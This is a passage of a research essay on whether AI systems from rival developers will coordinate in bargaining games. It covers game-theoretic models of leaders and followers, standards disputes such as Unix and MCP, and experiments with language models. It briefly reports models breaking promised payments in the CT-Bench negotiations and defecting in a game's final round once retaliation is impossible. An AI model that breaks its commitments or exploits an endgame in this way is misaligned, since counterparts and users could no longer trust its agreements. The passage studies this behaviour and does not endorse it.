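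Developers might even become compatible without knowing that they have a coordination problem. In Torges's scenario, two labs release systems well short of transformative AI, and the systems interact badly. Neither lab understands why, but each adjusts its algorithms until later versions are compatible, and the compatibility carries over to their most powerful systems. This adjustment is easier because an unaware lab has no reason to hold out for the rule it prefers. The labs could still fail to match if both switch at the same time. If each switches with a probability of one half after a clash, there is a one-half chance that exactly one switches and they match.

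Torges says that this path requires repeated releases and good feedback. Both labs must notice when their systems interact badly, and those failures must resemble the ones that matter later. Systems that learn to split the gains from small trades may never have faced a threat of war. Successive generations of systems must also bargain in similar ways, and only testing can show whether they do.

### Fewer rounds and rising stakes

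Torges expects the chance of success by trial and error to depend heavily on how fast and how continuously AI develops. If developers release a version every three months, a two-year takeoff gives them eight rounds, but a six-month takeoff gives them only two, which leaves little time to find a problem, fix it and check the fix.

A short horizon also weakens the case for holding out. If there are N equally important rounds and no discounting, losing k of them to get 3 in each of the rest beats giving way at once only if k is less than N/3. Holding out can therefore be worth losing two rounds out of eight, but not even one out of two or three. Fearon finds the same effect in his model when the gains from cooperation have an expiry date. A fast takeoff would thus give developers less opportunity to learn but also less reason to hold out, and it is unclear which matters more.

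Rising stakes make holding out more attractive. Suppose there are five rounds and the stakes double each time, so that the rounds count for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Giving way at once yields 2 × 31 = 62, while losing the first three rounds and winning the last two yields 3 × 24 = 72. If all five rounds counted equally, holding out would beat giving way only if the player lost no more than one round. When later systems matter much more than earlier ones, developers can use the early rounds to build a reputation for stubbornness while risking little.

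Rising stakes also complicate turn-taking, because the last round in this example outweighs the first four combined. The players can still finish almost even, with totals of 78 and 77, if one gets its favourite match in the last round and the other gets its favourite in all the earlier ones. But if the first four rounds count for 1 each and the last for 100, the same arrangement gives them 308 and 212. That is close to the 3 to 2 ratio of a single game, so taking turns leaves almost the whole dispute unresolved.

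Even the balanced version depends on trust. The player who benefits from the early rounds must give way in the last one, but it may refuse, because it has already had its turns and its rival has no later round in which to respond. A rival that expects this may not agree to the schedule.

Turn-taking is more likely to last if nobody can tell which version will be decisive. Alternating then resembles a coin toss, since each developer has a roughly equal chance of having its turn when the decisive version is deployed. Developers would lose this advantage as they became better at forecasting takeoff.

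### When releases are staggered

Torges's comparison with repeated play leaves out the order of moves within each round. Standard repeated games assume that both players choose at the same time, but developers release their systems at different times. Each can therefore respond to its rival's latest version if it can work out how that version bargains.

Taking turns helps a great deal in pure coordination games, where players always receive identical payoffs. When two such players move simultaneously, they can stay stuck at an inferior match forever, because each expects the other to stay there. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) proves that if the players instead take turns revising their choices after the first move, and are patient enough, every equilibrium leads to the best match.

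Suppose that matching on B pays both players 2, matching on S pays both 1, and they are currently at S. The proof has two steps:

- Once the players reach B, neither leaves. A player would leave only if staying brought a punishment later. But identical payoffs mean that the punisher suffers as much as its target, so it would need the threat of an even worse punishment to make it act. That threat would need another behind it, and so on. The losses would have to keep growing, which is impossible because payoffs have a lower limit.
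- A patient player can therefore switch to B alone. It gets 0 until the other player's next move, but the other player will then follow, and both get 2 from then on. With these payoffs, the switch is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.5.

If developers do not know which arrangement favours them, staggered releases would therefore let them choose the same one without negotiating, since whoever releases next can copy the other.

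The proof fails when interests conflict, because punishing no longer hurts both players equally. Player 2 can credibly threaten to keep clashing by staying at S, because if player 1 eventually follows, player 2 will gain from the clash and player 1 will lose. Lagunoff and Matsui point to a theorem by Prajit Dutta which implies that, in such games, patient players who take turns moving can end up with almost any payoffs that are better for each than the worst the other could force on it. *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Yoon, 2001) proves a similar result for a broad class of staggered games. The players could therefore settle on either match, or clash for a long time.

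Less patient players sometimes have a more predictable outcome. Ambrus and Ishii (2015), in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, analyse Battle of the Sexes games in which players can revise their choices at random times and respond only to each other's current choice. The match player 1 prefers is the only lasting outcome if player 1 would rather wait through a mismatch than give way, player 2 would not, and one further condition on the payoffs holds.

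In the 3, 2 game, player 1 is willing to wait if 3m is greater than 2, and player 2 is unwilling if 3m is less than 2. These conditions cannot both hold, so no level of patience singles out one match. Now suppose B gives the players payoffs of 4 and 2, and S gives them 2 and 3. Player 1 is willing to wait if m is above 1/2, and player 2 is unwilling if m is below 2/3. Between those values, B is the only lasting outcome. Developers would fall in this narrow range only if they valued the next release period about half to two-thirds as much as the current one. That seems too impatient for ordinary product planning, but might be reasonable if there were a large chance that the race would end before the next release.

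A decisive last round can also determine which outcome players reach. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) studies players who can revise their choices at random times before a deadline, when only the final choices count. Even with opposing interests, the outcome is almost always unique if the deadline is far enough away. Which outcome they reach depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise.

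In the 3, 2 game, suppose player 1 revises once a year on average and player 2 twice a year. If they are mismatched with less than about five and a half months left, each gives way at its next opportunity because it might not get another. With more time than that, player 1 prefers to wait, since player 2 will probably get a chance to revise first. Player 2 would need nearly eight months left for waiting to pay off, but it knows that player 1 will be holding out with that much time left. Player 2 therefore gives way, and they match on B.

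The developer that updates less often wins because it is less able to change its design. If both updated equally often, neither would have this advantage and the outcome would again be undetermined. The result also requires both developers to know the deadline and each other's current design, but in a takeoff they may know neither.

Staggered releases give each developer a turn as the follower, but a follower has a strong reason to match the leader's design only if it expects that design to last. If the leader can still change it in the next version, the follower may hold out until then.

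## A clear lead as a first move

When a leader's design is permanently fixed, its rival faces a much simpler problem. Game theorists solve it by backward induction, working out what the last player would do in each case and then doing the same for the player before.

Suppose player 1 leads in the 3, 2 game. Player 2 will match whatever player 1 has picked, because failing to match gives it 0. Player 1 therefore picks the match it prefers, which is B. Torges calls this "pre-emption". One-way messages had nearly the same effect in the laboratory.

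Coordination in this sense means that the follower adapts to terms it did not choose, and those terms can be poor. In the lopsided game, matching on B gives the leader 4 and the follower 1, while matching on S gives each 2. By the same reasoning, the leader chooses B and gets four-fifths of the total.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes firms' choice of technical standards as a game of this kind. Both firms gain from compatibility, but the firm whose technology becomes the standard gains more. The follower compares only its own payoffs from matching the leader and from using its own technology, so the leader's extra gain doesn't affect its decision. The extra gain does affect how much each firm wants to be the leader.

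### When the follower adapts

The argument depends on five premises:

- The follower can see what the leader chose.
- The leader cannot cheaply reverse its choice.
- The follower can copy the design, or at least make its own design compatible.
- Matching is better for the follower than its best alternative.
- The follower does not expect to overtake the leader soon.

The follower does not need to be certain that the leader chose B. If it thinks the probability is p, it expects 2p from choosing B and 3(1 − p) from choosing S, so it chooses B when p is above 60%. A published specification would easily make the follower that confident, but a press release might not, because a leader can announce B before committing to it.

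The advantage goes to the developer whose choice becomes fixed first, which need not be the one that released first. Suppose the leader has picked B but can still switch, for example by retraining its system over a weekend, and switching lowers its payoff by c. If the follower then commits irrevocably to S, the leader gets 2 − c by switching and 0 by staying, so it switches if c is below 2. A follower that knows this picks S and gets 3.

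An AI system's decision rule could be difficult to copy. Torges notes that even identical training procedures can produce incompatible decision rules, because training starts from random values. A follower that obtained the leader's whole training procedure might still end up with a system that clashes with the leader's. Testing the two systems against each other would help, since the follower could adjust its own until they dealt well with each other, without having to work out the leader's rule.

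The leader must also want compatibility. Farrell and Simcoe recount that Atari built a converter so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console. Nintendo, which gained from incompatibility, blocked the converter by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip in each game. An AI developer that expected to win any conflict might also prefer to stay incompatible, in which case the two developers would no longer be playing a coordination game.

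### Refusing the leader's terms

In the lopsided game, a follower offered 1 accepts if it would get 0 by refusing, but refuses if it could get 1.5 that way, perhaps by doing business with a third developer. A leader that knows the follower would refuse picks S instead. The follower then accepts 2, and the two still coordinate, but on more equal terms.

Coordination can fail when the leader does not know what the follower's alternative is worth. Let u be the probability that the follower would refuse B, and suppose a refusal leaves the leader with nothing. Picking B gives the leader 4(1 − u) on average and picking S gives it a safe 2, so B is better whenever u is below one half. A perfectly rational leader might therefore accept a risk of failure of almost 50%, even if it knows everything about the game except the value of the follower's alternative.

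People also refuse offers that are better than their alternative. Responders in the ultimatum game have turned down low offers since the first experiments in 1982. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) summarises several studies in which language models did the same unless told to act as pure maximisers, though the pattern varied with the model and the prompt. Torges cites a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), which found that responders differed systematically between cultures while proposers did not. If that holds more widely, a leader could easily misjudge what a follower from another culture will accept.

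These sums were small, and a company's board might accept terms that a student would reject out of annoyance. But refusing can also be a sensible policy. If the leader knows in advance that the follower never accepts less than 2, the leader's best choice is S. The follower set its policy before the leader chose, so the follower has in effect moved first.

In one case from the computer industry, large firms refused. Saloner (1988), *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, a paper partly funded by one of the parties, describes the dispute over Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned. While regulation kept AT&T out of the computer business, it more or less gave Unix away, and other manufacturers built their own versions. In early 1988, AT&T agreed to develop the next version with Sun Microsystems and tightened its licence terms. Rivals feared that they would always bring new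 Unix products to market later than AT&T and Sun. That May, IBM, DEC, Hewlett-Packard and four other companies announced the Open Software Foundation, with IBM's version of Unix as its starting point. AT&T's allies formed their own group in October, and Saloner saw a substantial possibility of two competing standards.

AT&T had a visible design that others could license, and manufacturers were willing to follow it while the terms were generous. They stopped when they expected worse terms and had IBM's version as an alternative. AI developers with strong systems of their own would be in a similar position.

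### Expecting to overtake

A follower that expects to take the lead could still match on B now, collect 2 per round, and set its own terms once it leads. Refusing makes sense only if matching now would make B harder to replace later.

With technical standards, matching a rival now often affects later rounds. Saloner explains that a system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use compatible products, so a firm that adopts a rival's standard enlarges the rival's base of users. If matching now means living with the rival's standard for good, a patient follower may prefer to lose a few rounds first, as in repeated play. Farrell and Simcoe add that firms may try to block or delay a standard when a rival is well ahead in implementing it, as happened with Wi-Fi.

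Followers sometimes overtake leaders. IBM lost control of the personal computer's design, and Google replaced AltaVista as the dominant search engine. Farrell and Simcoe cite Timothy Bresnahan's suggestion that such reversals usually need disruptive change in a neighbouring technology, because attacking an established leader directly is so hard. They note that reversals are too rare to test this properly. In AI, a follower's expectations might matter more than its real prospects, because a laboratory that wrongly believes its next model will take the lead has the same reason to hold out as one that is right.

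### The race to move first

As in a commitment race, both developers would like to go first. Torges raises this problem against one of his own proposals, a requirement to test each new system against existing ones in a closed environment before release. Under this rule, later developers would adapt to whichever system came first, even if nobody understood the coordination problem. But developers might race harder to deploy first and select the outcome they like best.

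A small example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose each of two developers can release sooner, perhaps by skipping some tests, but loses 0.4 from its payoff if it does. If only one rushes, it leads, and if both or neither rush, each has an even chance.

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2.6 |
| **Player 1 rushes** | 2.6, 2 | 2.1, 2.1 |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 2.1 instead of 2.5. They still match, but competing for the first move creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gains from rushing whenever the penalty for rushing is less than 0.5, half the difference between leading and following.

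A very large lead removes the temptation to rush, because rushing cannot change who comes first. The temptation is strongest when developers are close together. Rushing can then do a second kind of harm, because if both hurry to settle their designs, neither may see the other's in time, and they are back to choosing simultaneously.

Developers might also commit to a bargaining rule before they understand it. *Co-opetition and Prelaunch in Standard Setting for Developing Technologies* presents an economic model in which a firm can profit by committing to a technology before it is fully developed, as happened with the Compact Disc. The risk for a music format is an inferior product, but an AI developer that committed early to a bargaining rule could be stuck with an untested policy on threats.

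Regulators could remove the prize for releasing first by testing every system against a neutral reference system instead of the first one released. But someone would have to choose the reference system's bargaining rule, and developers would have the usual reasons to disagree about it.

### Committees and market leaders

Economists have compared following a leader with negotiating first. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, model three ways in which firms might settle on a compatible standard. In a committee, firms negotiate before any of them makes an irrevocable choice. Under market leadership, they do not talk, and coordination succeeds if one firm commits and the others follow. In a hybrid of the two, firms negotiate but can also commit unilaterally at any time.

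They find that the committee is slower but more likely to achieve coordination, and that it does better overall even after counting the value of speed.

The 3, 2 game illustrates why. For the market, suppose that in each round each player either commits permanently to its favourite or waits. If one commits, the other follows. If both commit in the same round, they are incompatible forever. The committee works like the repeated game in the previous section, where nothing is final until the players match. In both cases, the players randomise, and payoffs lose 10% of their value with each round of delay.

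| | Chance of permanent mismatch | Average rounds lost before the outcome | Expected payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 26% | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Committee | 0% | 2.7 | 1.96 |

The market is quick because each player fears being second, and it fails when both act on that fear at once. A clear lead avoids this failure because the order of moves is already settled. So Farrell and Saloner's result counts against relying on a leader to emerge when two developers are close, but not against Torges's claim about clear leads.

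Their most surprising finding is that the hybrid improves on the committee, even though it lets firms walk out of negotiations and commit unilaterally. Farrell and Simcoe explain that unilateral moves speed up the process, while the committee still reduces the chance that firms split between standards. The more coordination matters relative to the conflict over terms, the more the hybrid resembles a pure committee. If a mismatch between AI systems could be catastrophic, developers in such a model would mostly negotiate and rarely commit unilaterally.

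Real committees can be very slow. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 1990 survey in which people who worked on standards named delay as a major problem. They also cite Simcoe's finding that delays at the Internet's main standards body grew as the Internet became commercial. A short takeoff might leave no time for such a slow process. Members are also usually free to ignore the committee's decisions, whereas the simple model treats an agreement as final.

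### The Model Context Protocol

AI developers have already followed a rival's lead at least once. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called the move notable partly because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. By December 2025, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had also adopted MCP, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that give models access to particular tools (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

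Most of the premises held. Anthropic had published the design, anyone could copy it for free, and a developer that refused to use it would have cut its models off from a growing stock of ready-made connections. Anthropic only had to release a usable design first, not be ahead of OpenAI in general, so its lead fits Torges's definition better than the everyday one.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP by donating it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Farrell and Simcoe describe earlier leaders doing the same to reassure others that they would not exploit their position, as Xerox did with the Ethernet networking standard. The donation may help to explain why rivals have kept using MCP, but it cannot explain why OpenAI adopted it, because OpenAI had done so more than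 eight months earlier.

MCP has also changed a great deal since they adopted it. The fifth version of the specification, released on 28 July 2026, replaced the core of the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's development kits at over 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' calls to tools through MCP more than doubled in August, to 98 times their January level. So a common design can survive a major revision if its users move together. That would make following a leader less risky for AI developers, since a follower would not be bound by the leader's original terms for ever.

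### Payments by AI agents

No single leader has emerged in payments by AI agents. When an agent buys something, the seller and the payment company need to know that a person authorised the purchase. Several groups have proposed protocols to handle this and other parts of the transaction. *Agentic Commerce Protocols* (Moraru, 2026) compares five: one from OpenAI and Stripe, one from Google and Shopify, another from Google, and one each from Visa and Mastercard. Google is behind two of them, which suggests that they are not all direct substitutes.

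The advantage of moving first is clearer in payments by AI agents than with MCP. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes payment companies racing to shape AI shopping while consumers still hesitate to let agents spend their money. *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, argues that in payments between businesses, the most valuable position is shifting to whoever determines what the software may do.

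The same companies are also negotiating. In August 2026, Visa, Mastercard, the stablecoin technology firm Rain and about two dozen others formed a group to standardise authorisation and risk management (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols for agents. This looks much like Farrell and Saloner's hybrid, in which firms talk while each also pushes its own design.

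There may never be one standard. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winner, because there probably won't be one. This need not be a coordination failure. Most shops already accept several kinds of payment card, and an online shop can support several protocols at some extra expense. A mismatch then costs a little money rather than the whole gain from trade, so no developer has much reason to switch to a rival's standard.

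Developers cannot avoid choosing between bargaining rules so easily. A system could understand five different rules for dividing a resource, but it would still have to apply one of them in each deal, and its counterpart might insist on another. OpenAI also gave up very little by adopting Anthropic's way of connecting models to tools, whereas adopting a rival's rule for dividing resources could mean accepting less in every later negotiation. The MCP case is good evidence that competing developers will copy a leader quickly when the terms hardly matter to them. Coordination on payment protocols, where the terms matter more, has so far been messier, even though it carries no risk of war.

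Protocols for communication between agents also don't settle what the agents will demand. Google announced one, Agent2Agent, in April 2025, and Albayaydh and Zhao count more than 150 organisations that have adopted it. They point out that it specifies how agents find each other, delegate tasks and exchange messages, but doesn't determine whether the resulting bargains are efficient or fair. Two agents could both follow it and still each demand 60% of the same resource.

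## How AI systems from different developers play coordination games

Developers who never notice the coordination problem might still end up with compatible systems, through similarity or trial and error. Researchers can test this on a small scale by having separately built systems play simple games. So far the results give some support to similarity and little to trial and error.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

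Stastny and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2021 by imitating two companies that train negotiating systems separately and then let them interact. Their agents were small programs that learned by playing one game many times. The researchers compared self-play, in which an agent plays with the partner it trained with, to cross-play, in which it plays with an agent from a separate training run.

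The experiments used four environments. Two had only one obvious way to cooperate: a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each hurts the other by taking coins of the other's colour. The other two were bargaining problems. One was a repeated version of the lopsided game described earlier, which pays 4 and 1 for matching on B and 2 each for matching on S. In the other, a modified Coin Game, the players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which gives the highest total payoff but favours one player. The other player can catch up by occasionally taking a different coin alone.

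In the first two environments, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had learned the same idea of fairness, and much worse if they had learned different ones.

The table gives cross-play scores for the modified Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation broke down, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of two principles. "Total" agents maximise the combined payoff, while "equality" agents also penalise inequality.

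| First agent | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one order and 0.92 in the other, probably because the game favours one player. If the disadvantaged player cares about equality, it takes some coins alone, and a "total" agent can mistake this for cheating and punish it. If the favoured player cares about equality instead, its partner has no reason to take coins alone, so there is nothing to punish. Two systems that cooperate well in one arrangement may therefore clash when their positions are reversed, and a developer that tested only the first arrangement would miss this.

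The experiments also support Torges's claim that identical training procedures can produce incompatible rules. Some agents used a learning method with no built-in principle of fairness. In the lopsided game, different runs of this method settled on different matches, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other. The researchers also trained agents on an explicit principle, maximising the total, but some of these agents learned the egalitarian match instead and were discarded.

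These agents had trained only on the game they played. Language models learn from huge and overlapping collections of human text, so they are more likely to share conventions.

### Flexibility and exploitation

Stastny and colleagues also built what they call norm-adaptive agents, each of which has a list of acceptable principles and starts by following one of them. If the agent detects that the other player is following a different principle, it picks again from its list. It punishes the other player only if a difference of principle does not explain that player's behaviour.

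This worked well. In the lopsided game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. In the modified Coin Game, making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

The drawback is that an agent that accepts either principle follows its rival's whenever the rival accepts only one. Suppose two developers can each build either a flexible system or one that insists on its favourite match in the lopsided game. Suppose also that two flexible systems are equally likely to settle on either match, and that any rounds they lose before settling don't count.

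| | Developer 2 insists on S | Developer 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 insists on B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Developer 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each developer does best to insist if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists. They still have a coordination problem, now over who will be flexible, so the regress continues.

Stastny and colleagues prove that the trade-off has no complete solution. Suppose agent 1 follows a B rule, agent 2 follows an S rule, and each rule is part of an equilibrium. Agent 1 cannot get more than 2 here, because otherwise it would also gain by switching to its B rule when both agents were supposed to follow S, and S would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, agent 2 cannot get more than 1. An agent that does better than this against rivals with other principles must be exploitable by some other agent. The fallback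 sets of DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé would secure these same payoffs of 2 and 1 in this game.

### Language models that play copies of themselves

Early language models played Battle of the Sexes poorly. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, which first appeared in 2023, Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even against a player that alternated between the two options. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's choice before making its own.

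*FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had four models play copies of themselves for ten rounds. A match paid 10 to one player and 7 to the other, so in the mixed equilibrium players would again match 48% of the time. In the first round, copies of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 tended to choose opposite options. By the last round, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always matched and copies of GPT-4o did moderately well, but copies of Llama 3.1 still mostly failed to match.

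The prompts also gave each agent a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality, and coordination dropped sharply when agents were selfish. A system's behaviour in such a game may therefore depend as much on its user's instructions as on its developer's training.

Letting the models talk did not help them coordinate. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) compared games with and without a message from each agent before every round. Over ten rounds, copies of GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination without messages, but improved only slightly with them. Copies of Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them, although messages seemed to help when the game was in Vietnamese. The confidence intervals were wide, so the harm from talking may not be real. But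 people also gained little when both players could send messages, so a similar result for language models would not be surprising.

Newer models can do much better, even without talking or learning from earlier rounds. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in games played only once. Each model was told that the other player was a copy of itself. Scores ran from −1 for the lowest possible joint payoff to 1 for the highest, with 0 for the payoff in the worst equilibrium where both players behave alike.

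GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes. In the version with payoffs of 3 and 2, those scores would mean matching 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. Several smaller models did far worse, including Gemma 4 e4B, whose score of −0.88 would mean matching about 6% of the time.

Copies of one model can fail badly because similarity helps only if the shared rule leads both players to the same option. Two copies that follow the rule "choose the match that gives me the higher payoff" will clash every time, while two that follow "choose the match that player 1 prefers" will always coordinate. Sinishaw and colleagues likewise suggest that players who reason identically have no way to break the tie. So even if two rival developers happened to build identical systems, those systems would not necessarily coordinate.

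The second rule seems to describe the results of *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), in which four open models from Meta and Alibaba played 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When the models had to answer immediately, three of the four coordinated almost perfectly, nearly always on Opera, which player A preferred. Player B went along even though its prompt showed that it would earn more from Football.

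When the models could reason step by step first, player B began to choose its own preferred option, and play moved further from equilibrium in three of the four models. More reasoning can therefore make coordination harder by making a player more aware of its own interests. Similarly, coordination fell in the human experiments when players knew who would gain from each match.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired the four models with each other and report that the equilibrium a pair reached depended on which model was player A. This result is encouraging for compatibility between different models, but real developers have no agreed player A. It may also reflect the order of the options, since the prompts listed Opera first.

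### Models from different developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Coordination scores were similar across models, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. But cooperation rates, measured mostly in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

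Each coordination score combines six games, so similar scores may not mean that systems from different developers will be compatible by default. Only two of the games are versions of Battle of the Sexes. Two are stag hunts, in which both players do best by taking the same risky option, and one is a test of focal points. The sixth is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so good players match half the time.

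A model that always matched in the stag hunts and the focal-point game, half the time in matching pennies, and 48% of the time in Battle of the Sexes would score 0.74 if all six games counted equally. That is near the middle of the range Affonso found. A typical score is therefore consistent with doing no better than the mixed equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes, the game that matters most here.

The scores also depend on who played whom. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played each other, while the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as always choosing A or alternating between A and B. A model that learns to match an opponent who always chooses A is acting like a follower adapting to a leader's fixed design. The frontier models' results are therefore more relevant to a clear lead than to a close race.

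A different game in the same study gives better evidence for compatibility by default. Two players each demand a share of 100 tokens. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. When different models played each other, their average demands clustered between 32% and 51%, so most pairs' average demands were compatible. Pairs of demands like the two for 60% in DiGiovanni's example don't seem to have been typical.

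Averages can hide clashes, though, because a model that alternates between demanding 30% and 70% also averages 50%. Modest demands can also waste resources. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, and two players who each demand 35% leave 30% unclaimed. The main weakness of this evidence is that the players had identical positions, which made an equal split the obvious choice. Stastny and colleagues found coordination problems in games where the positions differed and reasonable principles supported different outcomes.

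Playing against other developers' models also made some difference in the cooperation games. Most of the sixteen models that played each other cooperated no more often with other models than with copies of themselves. A developer that tests its system only against copies of itself may therefore overestimate how often it will cooperate with other systems, as in Stastny and colleagues' experiments.

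### Changes between versions

Trial and error works only if successive versions bargain in similar ways. Affonso found that cooperation changed greatly between versions, in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. In the main OpenAI comparison, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but these models belong to different product tiers, so the table follows each product line separately.

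| Product line | Cooperation rate, from earlier to later versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | 50.3% (4o), 38.5% (4.1), 6.3% (5) |
| OpenAI, full-size | 53.7% (4.1), 23.0% (5.3), 48.4% (5.4) |
| Google, Flash | 8.3% (2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
| Google, Pro | 56.2% (3), 35.7% (3.1) |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5), 70.9% (4.6) |
| Anthropic, Opus | 70.4% (4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because the Mini and Flash models also played other models, while the rest played only fixed strategies. But the gap between the most and least cooperative models is too large for the difference in opponents to explain. After the other player had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

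The gap in cooperation between OpenAI's Mini models and Google's Flash models went from 42 percentage points to 10 and then to 50, so the two lines were not converging. The gap narrowed and widened as one line's cooperation fell below the other's. The larger models followed neither line's trend. GPT-5.4 was much more cooperative than GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was less cooperative than Gemini 3 Pro. Both changes are larger than the margins of error, although each frontier figure comes from fewer than a hundred trials. The cooperation of Anthropic's frontier models was steady over the two versions tested.

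This is evidence against convergence through successive releases, at least when developers are not trying for it. If a company adjusted its system to suit a rival's current version, the rival's next version might behave quite differently. But the evidence is indirect, because most of these games are not coordination games. Affonso also found that models with high cooperation rates did not demand less in bargaining, so a system's readiness to cooperate could change a lot while its bargaining demands stayed the same.

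Behaviour can also change within a single game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer respond. GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to under 2%, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 57%. Theory predicts a drop to zero for a player that cares only about its own payoff and knows when the game will end. This drop is a bad sign for turn-taking when the last turn matters most. It is also a bad sign for tests on early versions, because a system that cooperated for nine rounds may not cooperate in the tenth if it knows the game is about to end.

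### Familiar games and low stakes

Models are trained on a lot of text about these games, and some of their behaviour seems to depend on recognising them. When Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors hunting for food, the models cooperated about as much as before and, when asked, identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a stronger effect of wording. In the prisoner's dilemma, their three larger models cooperated in every round when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not when the options had neutral labels. They then generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. The best of the four models came close to an equilibrium in 42% of these games, and the worst in none. Good coordination in a textbook Battle of the Sexes may therefore be weak evidence of how well models would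 coordinate in an unfamiliar negotiation, such as one over computing power.

Affonso used neutral letters for the options, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, since the payoffs were standard. In all these experiments, the models played for points and lost nothing else if they clashed. Evidence from human players suggests that higher stakes would not change the match rate much when players cannot talk. This is less clear for language models, since Affonso cites work in which their cooperation varied with the stakes. Most of the models tested are also small or old, and developers have since released stronger ones. None of these studies reports how often frontier models from different developers match in Battle of the Sexes.

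### Contracts between unequal players

Real developers will often have unequal bargaining positions, and they may be able to sign enforceable agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions with a benchmark called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares. Each must give up a chip of the matching colour for every square, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

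On the asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips. Without a deal, Red gets up to 70 points and Blue gets nothing. If Red supplies the chip for one of Blue's squares and gets nothing back, Red ends up with 65 points and Blue with 75. If Blue supplies the chips for two of Red's squares in return, Red ends up with 75 and Blue with 65, so both do better than without a deal.

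Six models played copies of themselves. Without contracts, none found a deal that benefited both players on any asymmetric board, partly because promises were not binding. The models failed to make between 1% (Haiku 4.5) and 94% (Qwen-3-30B) of the payments they promised.

The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts before moving. In one version, the players agreed who would pay for which squares, and the software enforced the deal. Across all the boards, this raised the joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the asymmetric boards, Blue's average score rose by 68% while Red's did not change significantly, so a company in Red's position would have little reason to want such a contract.

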